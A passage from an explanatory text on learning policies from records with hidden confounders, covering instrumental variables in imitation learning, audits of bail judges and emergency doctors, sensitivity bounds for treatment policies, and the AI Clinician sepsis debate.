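where ε is the visible error, T is the number of steps and c depends on the noise. The bound assumes that the same kind of wind blows when the learner flies. On a calmer day, the learner may fly straighter than the pilot did. The factor T² reflects ordinary drift, which removing the noise doesn't cure.

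### Gusts that last longer

If each gust affects three successive actions, the previous state is no longer a valid instrument, because one of the gusts affecting the present action also affected that state. An older state can be used instead, but it predicts the present state less well. Swamy and colleagues calculated κ for a linear control problem and found that it grew as the noise lasted longer.

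An instrument that is both weak and slightly contaminated is especially bad. Suppose that s = wz + u, and that z has a correlation of 0.1 with the disturbance. The estimated slope is then

1 + 0.1 / (w + 0.1)

With w = 1, this is 1.09, close to the truth. With w = 0.1, it is 1.5, as wrong as the ordinary regression in the original example. So the instrument is contaminated if the engineer looks back too few steps and weak if they look back too many.

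In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to find from the data how many steps back the instrument should be. They show that both DoubIL and ResiduIL get much worse when the noise affects three actions and the instrument is still the previous state. Their method tests earlier states, starting with the most recent. For each candidate, it fits a policy using that state as the instrument and subtracts the policy's output from the recorded action. It accepts the candidate if the remainder is statistically independent of that state, and otherwise goes back another step.

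A valid instrument always passes this test, given unlimited data, but an invalid one may pass too. In a linear model where all the noise is normally distributed, every candidate passes, because the fitting step makes the remainder uncorrelated with the candidate, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues therefore require some of the noise to be non-normal. For non-linear models, they assume that a wrong policy always leaves some dependence between the remainder and the candidate, which is almost the same as assuming that the test works.

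In simulations on the same three tasks, the method eventually chose a valid instrument more than 80 per cent of the time, and about 90 per cent of the time on the two running robots. The noise lasted from three to seven steps and followed several distributions, including the normal distribution. The robots' non-linear movements apparently allowed the test to work even with normal noise. Policies trained with the chosen instruments did better than those that always used the previous state as the instrument, particularly when there were few demonstrations.

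The method chooses wrongly in up to a fifth of cases, which is still a serious weakness if nobody can check the choice. It accepts the first state for which it finds no dependence, so with too little data it can stop too early. Zeng and colleagues also warn that it may do worse if the way the noise acts changes over time.

### When the expert also knows something

A pilot may be disturbed by a wind they can't measure and also know a destination that the log leaves out. The wind calls for an instrument, and the missing destination calls for clues from the history. Shao and colleagues combine the two problems in one model:

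aₜ = π(sₜ, vₜ) + uₜ

Here v is what the expert can see and the imitator can't, and u is noise that neither can see. Both may change during an episode. The imitator's target is the expert's intended action, averaged over the values of v that the history makes plausible. As in the air fare example, plain cloning with history also reproduces part of the noise.

They assume that the noise is additive and that noise k steps apart is independent. The history up to k steps ago, written hₜ₋ₖ, then tells us nothing about the present noise. If we average over all moments with the same older history, the noise cancels, so the target policy must satisfy

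E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The older history is the instrument, but the policy can use the whole history to infer v. The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to generate the latest k steps from the older history, then trains a policy on the generated histories.

The guarantee extends the one for noise alone. The shortfall in total reward is at most

T² × (c × ε × ν + 2δ)

where ν plays the same role as κ and never falls as k increases. The new term, δ, measures how much the history leaves unknown about v. More data can reduce ε but not δ. The bound can also be very loose. If each step earns between 0 and 1, a 500-step episode is worth at most 500, but a δ of just 0.01 already makes the bound 5,000. It shows which factors matter, but it doesn't promise good performance on a task of that length.

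The experiments used a simulated version of the air-fare example and the HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper tasks. In those three tasks, the target speed changed and only the expert could see it. Each method learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. DML-IL got the highest reward on every task. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer the season or the target speed. On the fares task, clones with and without history did little better than random play, so history did not help unless the noise was also dealt with.

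The fares task was a severe test because the disturbance was typically as large as the biggest action the expert could intend. The robot tasks were easier in another way, because the experimenters rescaled the recorded positions so that the target speed could be inferred from the history. When noise lasted for 20 steps in the fares task, DML-IL did about as well as ResiduIL, because history that old contained little information about the current season.

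### Choosing how far to look back

DML-IL requires k as an input. Any value at least as large as the true one is valid, but a value larger than necessary weakens the instrument. Shao and colleagues tested values that were too small, using tasks where the noise lasted ten steps. A score of 1 matches an expert without noise, and 0 matches random play. The correlations below follow from how they generated the noise.

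| k given to the method | Correlation between noise now and k steps ago | HalfCheetah score | Air-fare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

On HalfCheetah, the method tolerated a fairly contaminated instrument, then lost half its score between k = 6 and k = 5. On air fares, its performance declined steadily. The HalfCheetah scores varied a lot between runs, so it is uncertain exactly where the drop occurs, but the two tasks clearly differ in how much error they allow. An engineer can't determine the right k from the recordings with certainty, and Shao and colleagues leave the choice to someone who knows the task.

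The choice of algorithm also matters. Two other methods for solving the same equation failed on Ant, and only one did well on air fares. Shao and colleagues attribute this mainly to unstable training with many inputs.

They consider additive noise a reasonable assumption for wind and costs, but not for much of medicine, where hidden factors often act in more complicated ways. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* uses noisy measurements of the hidden state instead of an instrument. Its method performed better than cloning on partly simulated patient data when conditions changed.

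### Where the frog game belongs

Shao and colleagues present their model as a generalisation of earlier work, including that of Ortega and colleagues. The related thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, classifies the hidden variable behind self-delusion as noise that the expert can't see. This appears to be a mistake, because the expert in the frog game is told where the prize is and acts on that tip, which makes the tip an expert-visible confounder by the thesis's definition.

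The other assumptions about noise don't fit the bandit either. The noise has to become independent of its earlier values after k steps, but the best arm stays the same for the whole game. The noise also must not affect the reward directly, whereas the best arm determines the payouts. The thesis puts the work of Vuorio and colleagues in the expert-visible category, although they studied the same bandit. Swamy likewise classes the problem of learners mistaking their own past actions for the expert's under facts that only the expert sees, not under noise.

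The expert knew the best arm when making every earlier pull, so none of them is independent of it, and none can serve as an instrument. The label matters because someone who treated the best arm as noise would look for an instrument among those pulls.

DML-IL can still produce self-delusion, even with the best arm in the right category. Its target policy infers the hidden fact from the history as if the expert had produced that history. Once the imitator acts, this is the same conditioning error as in the bandit. The error was probably small in the robot experiments, where the recorded positions revealed the target speed. With less informative observations, an imitator could remove all the noise from its demonstrations and still treat its own guesses as the expert's knowledge.

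## Bail decisions and tests for unrecorded information

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built the hidden variable themselves, so they knew that it existed and that it mattered. With records of human decisions, they usually can't be sure of either. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge sees the defendant in court and hears the lawyers, but the dataset contains only the file. What the judge notices in court may be useful or a distraction.

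Suppose the judge has useful information that is not in the file. Of 100 defendants with identical files, 50 each have a 10 per cent chance of reoffending if released, and the other 50 each have a 50 per cent chance. The judge can tell the two groups apart and releases only the lower-risk group. The log then contains 50 detentions and 50 releases, with five new offences among the people released.

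An exact clone is trained on 100 identical files, half of them marked "release", so it releases half the defendants at random. The people it releases come equally from both groups, and 30 per cent of them reoffend. A risk model trained only on the released defendants, 10 per cent of whom reoffend, predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone with this file. A court that relied on it might release all 100 defendants expecting ten new offences, when there would be 30.

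*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the difficulty behind the risk model's error. The record contains outcomes only for the people the human decision-maker released, so nobody knows what the others would have done. As with the frog game, a different situation could have produced the same log. If all 100 defendants had a 10 per cent risk and the judge released half of them on a whim, the risk model would be right, and the 50 detentions would have no basis in risk.

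### Judges who differ in leniency

Court records show many demonstrators handling similar cases, which most robot recordings don't. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the judges' caseloads are alike on average, even in ways that the files don't show.

Suppose a second judge releases all 100 defendants with this file, and 30 reoffend. If the first judge had also released all 100, about 30 would have reoffended. Only five of those the first judge released did so, so the other 25 must be among the 50 detained, whose risk was therefore 50 per cent. The first judge evidently knew something that wasn't in the file. If only ten of the second judge's defendants had reoffended, the first judge's choices would have been no better than random.

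Real judges rarely release everyone, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method they call contraction. It starts with the people a lenient judge released and calculates what would have happened if a model had detained more of them. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 reoffend, while a strict judge releases 70 of 100 and 12 reoffend. Contraction ranks the lenient judge's 90 by predicted risk and removes the riskiest 20. If nine of those 20 reoffended, the remaining 70 include nine reoffenders, compared with 12 among the strict judge's 70. The record contains every outcome used in this calculation. But the lenient judge chose the first ten people to detain, perhaps using something noticed in court, so the result reflects the decisions of both the judge and the model.

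*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied leniency comparisons to bail decisions in New York City. The data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on pretrial release. In one simulation, a model's decisions reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model's decisions could also reduce racial disparities at the same time.

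Contraction alone can't produce these citywide figures. A rule that reduces crime at the same jailing rate has to release some people whom the judges detained, so the figures depend on an estimate of what those people would have done if released.

The estimate is hardest for defendants whom nearly every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the standard statistical corrections often fail here, even if the data include everything the judges knew. It proposes treating consistent human decisions as if they were outcomes. This makes sense if the judges agree because they are right, but the model will also learn any prejudice they share as if it were fact.

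### When a detention is provably a mistake

A judge who detains someone the model would release may have different priorities, such as leniency towards the young, or may know something that isn't in the file, rather than having misjudged the risk. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) proves that without further assumptions one of these two explanations is always possible, so no pattern of releases can show that a judge is mispredicting.

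Rambachan also argues that Kleinberg and colleagues needed strong assumptions because they compared the model with all the judges pooled together. Their comparison supports conclusions about the judges' predictions only if every judge has the same priorities and the same kind of private information, and if those priorities don't depend on who the defendant is.

Rambachan's own test examines judges one at a time and needs two weaker assumptions. The researcher must name some recorded facts that matter to the judge only as signs of risk, and must be able to put an upper bound on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear in court if released.

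In an invented example, a judge may be more lenient towards young people, but cares about a defendant's past record only because it helps to predict missed hearings. Among young defendants with long records, 45 per cent of those the judge releases miss court. Among young defendants with short records, the judge releases 60 of 100, and three of those 60 miss court.

Lenient judges release 90 of 100 similar defendants with short records, and nine miss court. Even if the other ten would all have missed it, the total is 19 in 100. So at most 16 of the first judge's 40 detained defendants, or 40 per cent, would have missed court. The first judge is therefore releasing people who miss court 45 per cent of the time and detaining people who would miss it at most 40 per cent of the time. Nothing the judge could have learned in court justifies this, because a judge with better information could have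 detained some of the first group, released as many of the second, and had fewer missed hearings.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, ran the test on the 25 judges with the most cases, roughly 243,000 in total. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that five to eight of these judges (20 to 32 per cent) made systematic mistakes, depending on which facts the judges might care about for their own sake. The largest violations all involved defendants whose files put them in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and the judges distinguished too little between these two groups.

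The test found no violations in the middle of the range. Perhaps judges learn useful information in court about less clear-cut cases, or the test isn't sensitive enough there. The test checks for mistakes that no private information could justify, so a judge who passes may still have no useful private information, and one who fails may have some.

Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that the result also depends on their assumption about priorities. Suppose a defendant is the only carer for a small child, and this is not in the file. It might make the defendant more likely to miss a hearing and the judge more reluctant to order jail. The judge would then appear to be mispredicting. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

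Where judges make mistakes matters for automation. Rambachan estimates that using an algorithm only at the extremes, for judges who make mistakes there, does not lower a worst-case measure of social welfare and can raise it by up to 20 per cent. Replacing these judges entirely can lower it by up to 25 per cent, depending on how one weighs detention against missed hearings.

### Judges and models of their own decisions

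Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured more directly what judges add. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may override an algorithm's recommendation. For each judge, they compared the rate of misconduct by defendants (missed hearings and new arrests) with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Holding the share fixed prevents judges from looking less accurate just because they are more lenient.

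The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose judges who release 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants see misconduct in 10 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 11 per cent. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 12 per cent. The researchers made such estimates at many score cutoffs, and other ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

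On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

To find out why, Angelova and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded information. This behavioural clone can't use anything the judges noticed only in court. The skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions, which suggests they had useful private information, while the other judges did worse than the model of theirs. So for most judges in this city, a copy would do better without the unrecorded information, because averaging over what a judge saw in court removes the distractions as well as the insights.

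The two groups used the recorded information in much the same way, but in a survey they reported paying attention to different things outside it. The skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the less skilled said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Such a case is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do, and misconduct didn't measurably change. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on these causes suggestive.

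The algorithm also changes the record that a later imitator would learn from. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, reports a natural experiment in which a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. An imitator trained on such decisions would partly be copying the earlier algorithm.

### Swapping decisions between matching patients

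*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that doesn't need judges of differing leniency. It pairs cases with identical or nearly identical records, swaps the human decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and checks whether the decisions then fit the outcomes less well. If the expert used only the record, the swaps shouldn't matter. Formally, this tests whether the expert's prediction and the outcome are independent given the record.

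A doctor sees two patients whose records match. The doctor admits one, who needs urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers without it. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct choices into two errors. A doctor with no information beyond the records would get such a pair right half the time. With six pairs of this kind, the chance of getting all six right by luck is 1 in 64, or less than 2 per cent. The chance of getting at least five right is 7 in 64, or 11 per cent, so that result would be weak evidence that the doctor had extra information. Pairs in which the decisions or the outcomes are the same provide no evidence, because swapping the decisions doesn't change the number of errors.

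Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors there often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The score leaves out some relevant facts, including whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about. Admission counted as the right decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or went home but returned within 30 days.

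| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients in need admitted | Share of others sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than a simple cutoff, partly because they admitted almost anyone who might be in danger. But they still had information beyond the nine facts. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. Using all 1,808 possible pairs, a few of them not exact matches, the figures were 66 and four, and neither result is plausibly due to chance.

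These counts also let us estimate how much accuracy a clone would lose. An exact clone of the doctors that had only the nine facts would do roughly the same thing as randomly reassigning decisions between patients with the same record. On average, a random swap adds one error for each of the 42 pairs and removes one for each of the two. The clone would therefore make about 40 more errors than the doctors on those 2,000 patients, a loss of two percentage points. The doctors' extra information increased the number of correct decisions only modestly.

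The test works in this hospital because the data include outcomes for nearly everyone. A different specialist decides on urgent procedures, and patients who were sent home and came back are also recorded. In bail data, many pairs would be missing the outcome for one of the two defendants. Alur and colleagues also warn that their method ignores any effect of the decision on the outcome. If admitted patients were more likely to get a procedure just because they were in the hospital, the doctors would appear to have foreseen the need for it.

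Matching is harder with long records, since few patients have hundreds of facts in common. This test matched patients on only nine facts, so the doctors' extra information may have been elsewhere in the hospital's files, where a better model could use it.

### Information that changes no decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that audits like this one measure the wrong thing, because a human may have information the model lacks without that information ever changing what the court or hospital should do.

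Suppose a defendant's file implies a 25 per cent risk, and a conversation in court would reveal that the true risk is either 10 or 40 per cent, with equal probability. If the court releases anyone whose risk is below 50 per cent, it will release this defendant either way, so the conversation improves the forecast without changing the decision. With a cutoff of 30 per cent, the conversation can change the decision, because the court should detain the defendant if the risk turns out to be 40 per cent.

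Shah and colleagues measure the difference with what they call boundary regret, the extra expected loss from keeping the model's choice after hearing from the human. A cutoff of 30 per cent makes sense if releasing someone who reoffends means a loss of 7 and detaining someone who wouldn't means a loss of 3. At a risk of 40 per cent, the expected loss is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for release and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for detention, so keeping the model's choice to release increases the expected loss by 1. This happens half the time, so consulting the human is worth 0.5 per case. Shah and colleagues prove that the average boundary regret always equals the value of consulting the human.

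They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists and five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each pair, they measured how much the radiologist's opinion improved the model's forecasts and how much it helped the decision.

| Treat if the probability is above | Average correlation between the two measures | Combinations where the opinion had any decision value |
|---|---|---|
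| 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 |
| 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 |
| 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 |

Only the weights given to the two kinds of error changed from row to row; the readers' opinions and the model's forecasts stayed the same. With the highest cutoff, the reader's opinion had no decision value in 97 per cent of the cases where reader and model disagreed most. But a diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the majority view of the other four radiologists, so a reader's advantage may come partly from predicting colleagues' opinions. The radiologists and the model also worked from the same images, so the experiment tests the value of better interpretation, not of facts missing from the record.

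The objection applies to the emergency department too. In each pair that counts, a wrong decision about the pair sends home one patient who needed care and admits one who didn't. Alur and colleagues point out that their result therefore doesn't depend on how much worse one error is than the other. This makes the evidence of extra information more robust, but it also means the test can't show when the hospital should act on that information. If sending home a patient in danger is bad enough compared with an unnecessary admission, the hospital should admit both patients, whatever the doctor has noticed.

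## Treatment records and bounds on what unrecorded severity can do

Unlike a bail court, a hospital often knows what happened to every patient. But it sees the result of only one choice per patient, so nobody knows how a treated patient would have done without treatment. Doctors also tend to treat the patients who look worst, and the database rarely records how a patient looked.

Suppose 200 patients have identical records. Half are severely ill and half mildly ill, and the doctor can tell which at the bedside. Treatment lowers the death rate from 50 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones.

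| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 | 20 | 10 |
| Mild | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 33 | 100 | 18 |

The log contains only the bottom row, where 33 per cent of treated patients and 18 per cent of untreated patients died. The treatment therefore looks dangerous, although it helps both groups. Treating everyone would lower deaths to 22.5 per cent, and treating no one would raise them to 30 per cent.

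A clone treats half the patients at random, and 26.25 per cent of all patients die. This is slightly more than the doctor's 25.5 per cent, because the clone can't direct the treatment to the severe cases, who gain most from it. A policy that chooses the action with the best recorded outcomes treats nobody. Its predicted death rate is 18 per cent, but the actual rate is 30 per cent, so trying to improve on the doctor this way is more dangerous here than copying the doctor.

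The bias can also make a treatment look too good. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes the Women's Health Initiative, which examined hormone replacement therapy in an observational study and a randomised trial. In the observational study, women on hormones had 40 to 50 per cent less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the hormone group had so much more of the disease that the researchers stopped that arm early. A common explanation is that women who chose hormones also exercised more and ate better.

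### How strong the hidden factor would have to be

If we put no limit on the hidden factor, the 200 records show only that the death rate from treating everyone could be anything from 16.5 to 66.5 per cent, because the 100 untreated patients might all have survived with treatment or all have died. Sensitivity analysis narrows this range by assuming a limit on how much the hidden factor influenced the doctor. We then raise the limit to find the point at which the conclusion changes.

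A common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, credit to a 2006 paper by Tan. Let e(x) be the share of patients with record x who get the treatment, and e(x, u) the true chance of treatment for a patient who also has the hidden condition u. The model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

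The hidden condition multiplies or divides the odds of treatment by at most Γ (gamma). If Γ = 1, the hidden condition has no effect on those odds. If Γ = 1.5 and doctors treat half of all similar patients, any one patient's chance of treatment lies between 40 and 60 per cent.

To estimate what would happen if everyone got the treatment, we give each treated patient a weight of 1 divided by their chance of treatment, so that they also stand for similar patients who went without. In the example, every weight would be 2 if nothing were hidden. With a hidden factor, the right weight lies somewhere between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ, which for Γ = 1.5 is between 1.67 and 2.5. The most favourable case for treatment gives the smallest weight to the treated patients who died and the largest to those who survived:

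33 × 1.67 / (33 × 1.67 + 67 × 2.5) = 24.7 per cent

The least favourable case for withholding treatment does the reverse with the untreated patients:

18 × 2.5 / (18 × 2.5 + 82 × 1.67) = 24.8 per cent

The two ranges now overlap, so a Γ of about 1.5 is enough to leave the ranking undetermined. This calculation ignores the fact that the weights in each group must average 2, because 100 patients represent 200. If we add that requirement, the ranges meet only when Γ reaches about 1.83.

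In the example, the doctor's odds of treating are 4 to 1 for severe patients, 1 to 4 for mild ones and even overall, so the true Γ is 4, well above either figure. At that level, even the tighter calculation gives ranges of 21 to 58 per cent for treating everyone and 11 to 45 per cent for treating no one. The true values lie inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so they don't show that the treatment works.

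The analyst has to choose Γ because it can't be estimated from the data. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and seeing how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age mattered more. An analyst who thinks no missing variable is as informative as age might accept a limit of about 1.2. That seems risky on a hospital ward, where the patient's appearance may influence the doctor more than anything in the file.

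### Departing from a baseline only when the data support it

Kallus and Zhou use these bounds to choose a policy. The analyst names a baseline, such as the current standard of care. For each candidate policy, the method finds the permitted weights that give the largest shortfall against the baseline, then picks the candidate whose largest shortfall is smallest. The baseline's shortfall against itself is zero, so the chosen policy should never do worse than the baseline, given enough data and a large enough Γ.

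How much this protects patients depends on both the baseline and Γ. In the invented example, suppose the baseline is to treat everyone. With Γ = 2, the method correctly keeps treating everyone, but with Γ = 1.2, treatment looks harmful and the method stops it. If the baseline is to treat nobody, the method leaves that in place whatever Γ is, and 30 per cent of patients die. This is because treatment already looks worse in the log, and a larger Γ makes the worst case for treatment worse still. Because the baseline must also be a rule that uses only the record, the method can guarantee doing no worse than a clone of the doctor, but not matching a doctor who can see the patients.

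Kallus and Zhou tested the method by learning policies from the hormone study's observational data on 48,458 women and scoring those policies on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an invented benefit of treatment, whose size they varied. When the benefit was moderate, standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better for some values of Γ. When treatment was good for almost everyone, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than the standard ones. Jin, Xu and colleagues later derived explicit formulas for the worst case under the same model (*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, 2025), but the analyst still has to supply Γ.

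### Ten small biases in a row

The problem is much worse in intensive care because each patient needs many decisions. Off-policy evaluation uses records produced under one policy to estimate how well a new one would do. The usual method gives each patient's record one weight per decision and multiplies the weights, so errors in the weights multiply too.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a treatment that has no effect. Half the patients will recover either way, but the doctor has some sense of which ones and treats them slightly more often. The paper's Γ compares two patients with the same record, rather than one patient with the average. By this definition, the doctor in the 200-patient example would have a Γ of 16. The doctor treats patients who will recover with probability √Γ /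 (1 + √Γ) and the others with probability 1 / (1 + √Γ).

For Γ = 2, these are 59 and 41 per cent. After one decision, 59 per cent of the treated patients recover, so the bias is modest. But each further treatment multiplies the odds that the patient is a future survivor by √2, much as each pull in the bandit multiplied the odds of the chosen arm. Among patients treated all ten times, the odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, so 97 per cent recover. Among those never treated, 3 per cent do. An evaluation based on these records would make a useless treatment look highly effective, and more patients would only make that result look more certain. Valid bounds have to allow for this, so after ten such decisions they rule out very little.

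Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that only one decision, at a known point, is confounded. Their example is sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. A doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded conditions, such as undiagnosed heart failure, while later decisions are assumed to follow protocols based on vital signs and laboratory results. In a sepsis simulator, they could show that giving antibiotics at the start was better as long as Γ was below 5.6. A simpler bound supported this conclusion only for Γ below 1.75.

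But they built the simulated data to satisfy the assumption, and that assumption may be optimistic for real wards, where staff keep looking at the patient after the first hour. They also found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps, because too few records resemble what the new policy would do. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the marginal sensitivity model to tasks with no fixed end, again by limiting the hidden influence on every decision.

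### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to learn treatment from hospital records. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The team trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 others. It sorts patients into 750 states using 48 recorded variables, and every four hours it picks one of 25 combinations of doses. Its reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise.

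On the test data, the team estimated the value of the system's policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. The death rate was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the system's recommendations, and it rose as doses went further above or below them.

That last pattern is weak evidence. In the 200-patient example, the harmful policy of treating nobody would pass the same test, because the death rate was 18 per cent among patients whose care matched that policy and 33 per cent among the rest. A doctor who gives an unusual dose may be responding to something not included in the 48 variables.

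Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the results in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. When they built their own version, a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the scoring method evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received neither drug, and these are the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI policy benefits in the same way, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do.

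The reply explains the odd score, but it also shows how easily a policy can score well in this kind of evaluation because of which patients happened to be treated as it recommends. This can happen even when the policy gives more of a drug, since those patients could still have been healthier than others in the same recorded state.

Some of the other evidence in the reply has the same gap. The team simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, and the model predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, almost exactly the real 22.5. This confirms that the model can predict what happens when doctors make the decisions, but a model of the frog game's log would also pass this test. The team also offered as a sign of safety that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of doctors had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237 states, the recommendation rests on a small minority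 of decisions, which doctors may have made for unrecorded reasons. The average record contained about 14 decisions, enough for small biases to build up.

Jeter's team used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so Komorowski and colleagues could fairly object that this was not a replication. They agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and needed testing on new patients.

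### What the trials have found

A randomised trial has since tested the general direction of the system's advice, though not the system itself. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran ARISE FLUIDS at 51 sites, with 1,000 emergency patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. One group got restricted fluids and early vasopressors, and the other got more fluids and later vasopressors. Median fluid intake over the first day was about 1.1 litres in the first group and about 2.2 litres in the second.

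In both groups, the median patient spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. With restricted fluids, 16.4 per cent of patients died, compared with 14.4 per cent with more fluids, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors reported fluid in the lungs less often with restricted fluids (0.6 against 5 per cent), but they knew which treatment each patient was getting, which may have affected their reports. CLOVERS, an earlier trial of restricted fluids, also found no reduction in deaths.

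So "less fluid, more vasopressor" doesn't seem to help on average, at least in the first day of care. A system that chose the right patients for each approach could still save lives. Peake and colleagues found no clear difference between their planned subgroups, but these were broad, such as patients over 65, and the AI Clinician distinguishes 750 states.

*The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) cites the lack of an average difference in trials as a reason to predict the best fluid strategy for each patient from observational data. It is reasonable to ask which strategy suits each patient, but randomization made the trial groups comparable, and predictions from observational data lack this protection against confounding.

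Another recent system, OVISS, learned from past records when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for critical-care doctors, suggests that such a system can "better infer causal links and avoid confounding" than an ordinary observational study, because it can combine many inputs that change over time. This is plausible for confounders in the record, but even a flexible model can't adjust for information it isn't given. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* makes a causal claim in its headline, but the article notes that no randomised trial has identified the best time to start the drug.

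The direct test would be to randomise patients between ordinary care and care guided by the system's individual recommendations. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a plan to run the AI Clinician at the bedside in four British intensive-care units with 64 patients. The pilot would test only whether this is feasible, in preparation for a larger trial of patient outcomes.

### Asking what the human was about to do

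Bounds do not reveal the hidden factor, but if the human is still present when the decision is made, asking what they intend to do may recover part of what they know. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a dishonest casino.

The casino has two slot machines. It has learned that a gambler's choice between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Each is true half the time. The machines detect both conditions, and the machine the gambler is naturally drawn to pays less.

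| Gambler | Lights | Natural choice | Chance of winning on that machine | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of 30 per cent, so inspectors pay randomly chosen gamblers to play a randomly chosen machine. They measure exactly 30 per cent on each, and the casino passes. Neither set of figures favours either machine, and standard bandit algorithms do no better than choosing a machine at random.

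But a gambler who notices which machine they are about to play, and then plays the other one, wins 45 per cent of the time. We can work this out without knowing about the drink or the lights. Half the people the inspectors sent to machine 1 would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15 per cent of the time. The overall win rate is 30 per cent, so the other half must win 45 per cent of the time.

The general rule is to choose the action a that maximises

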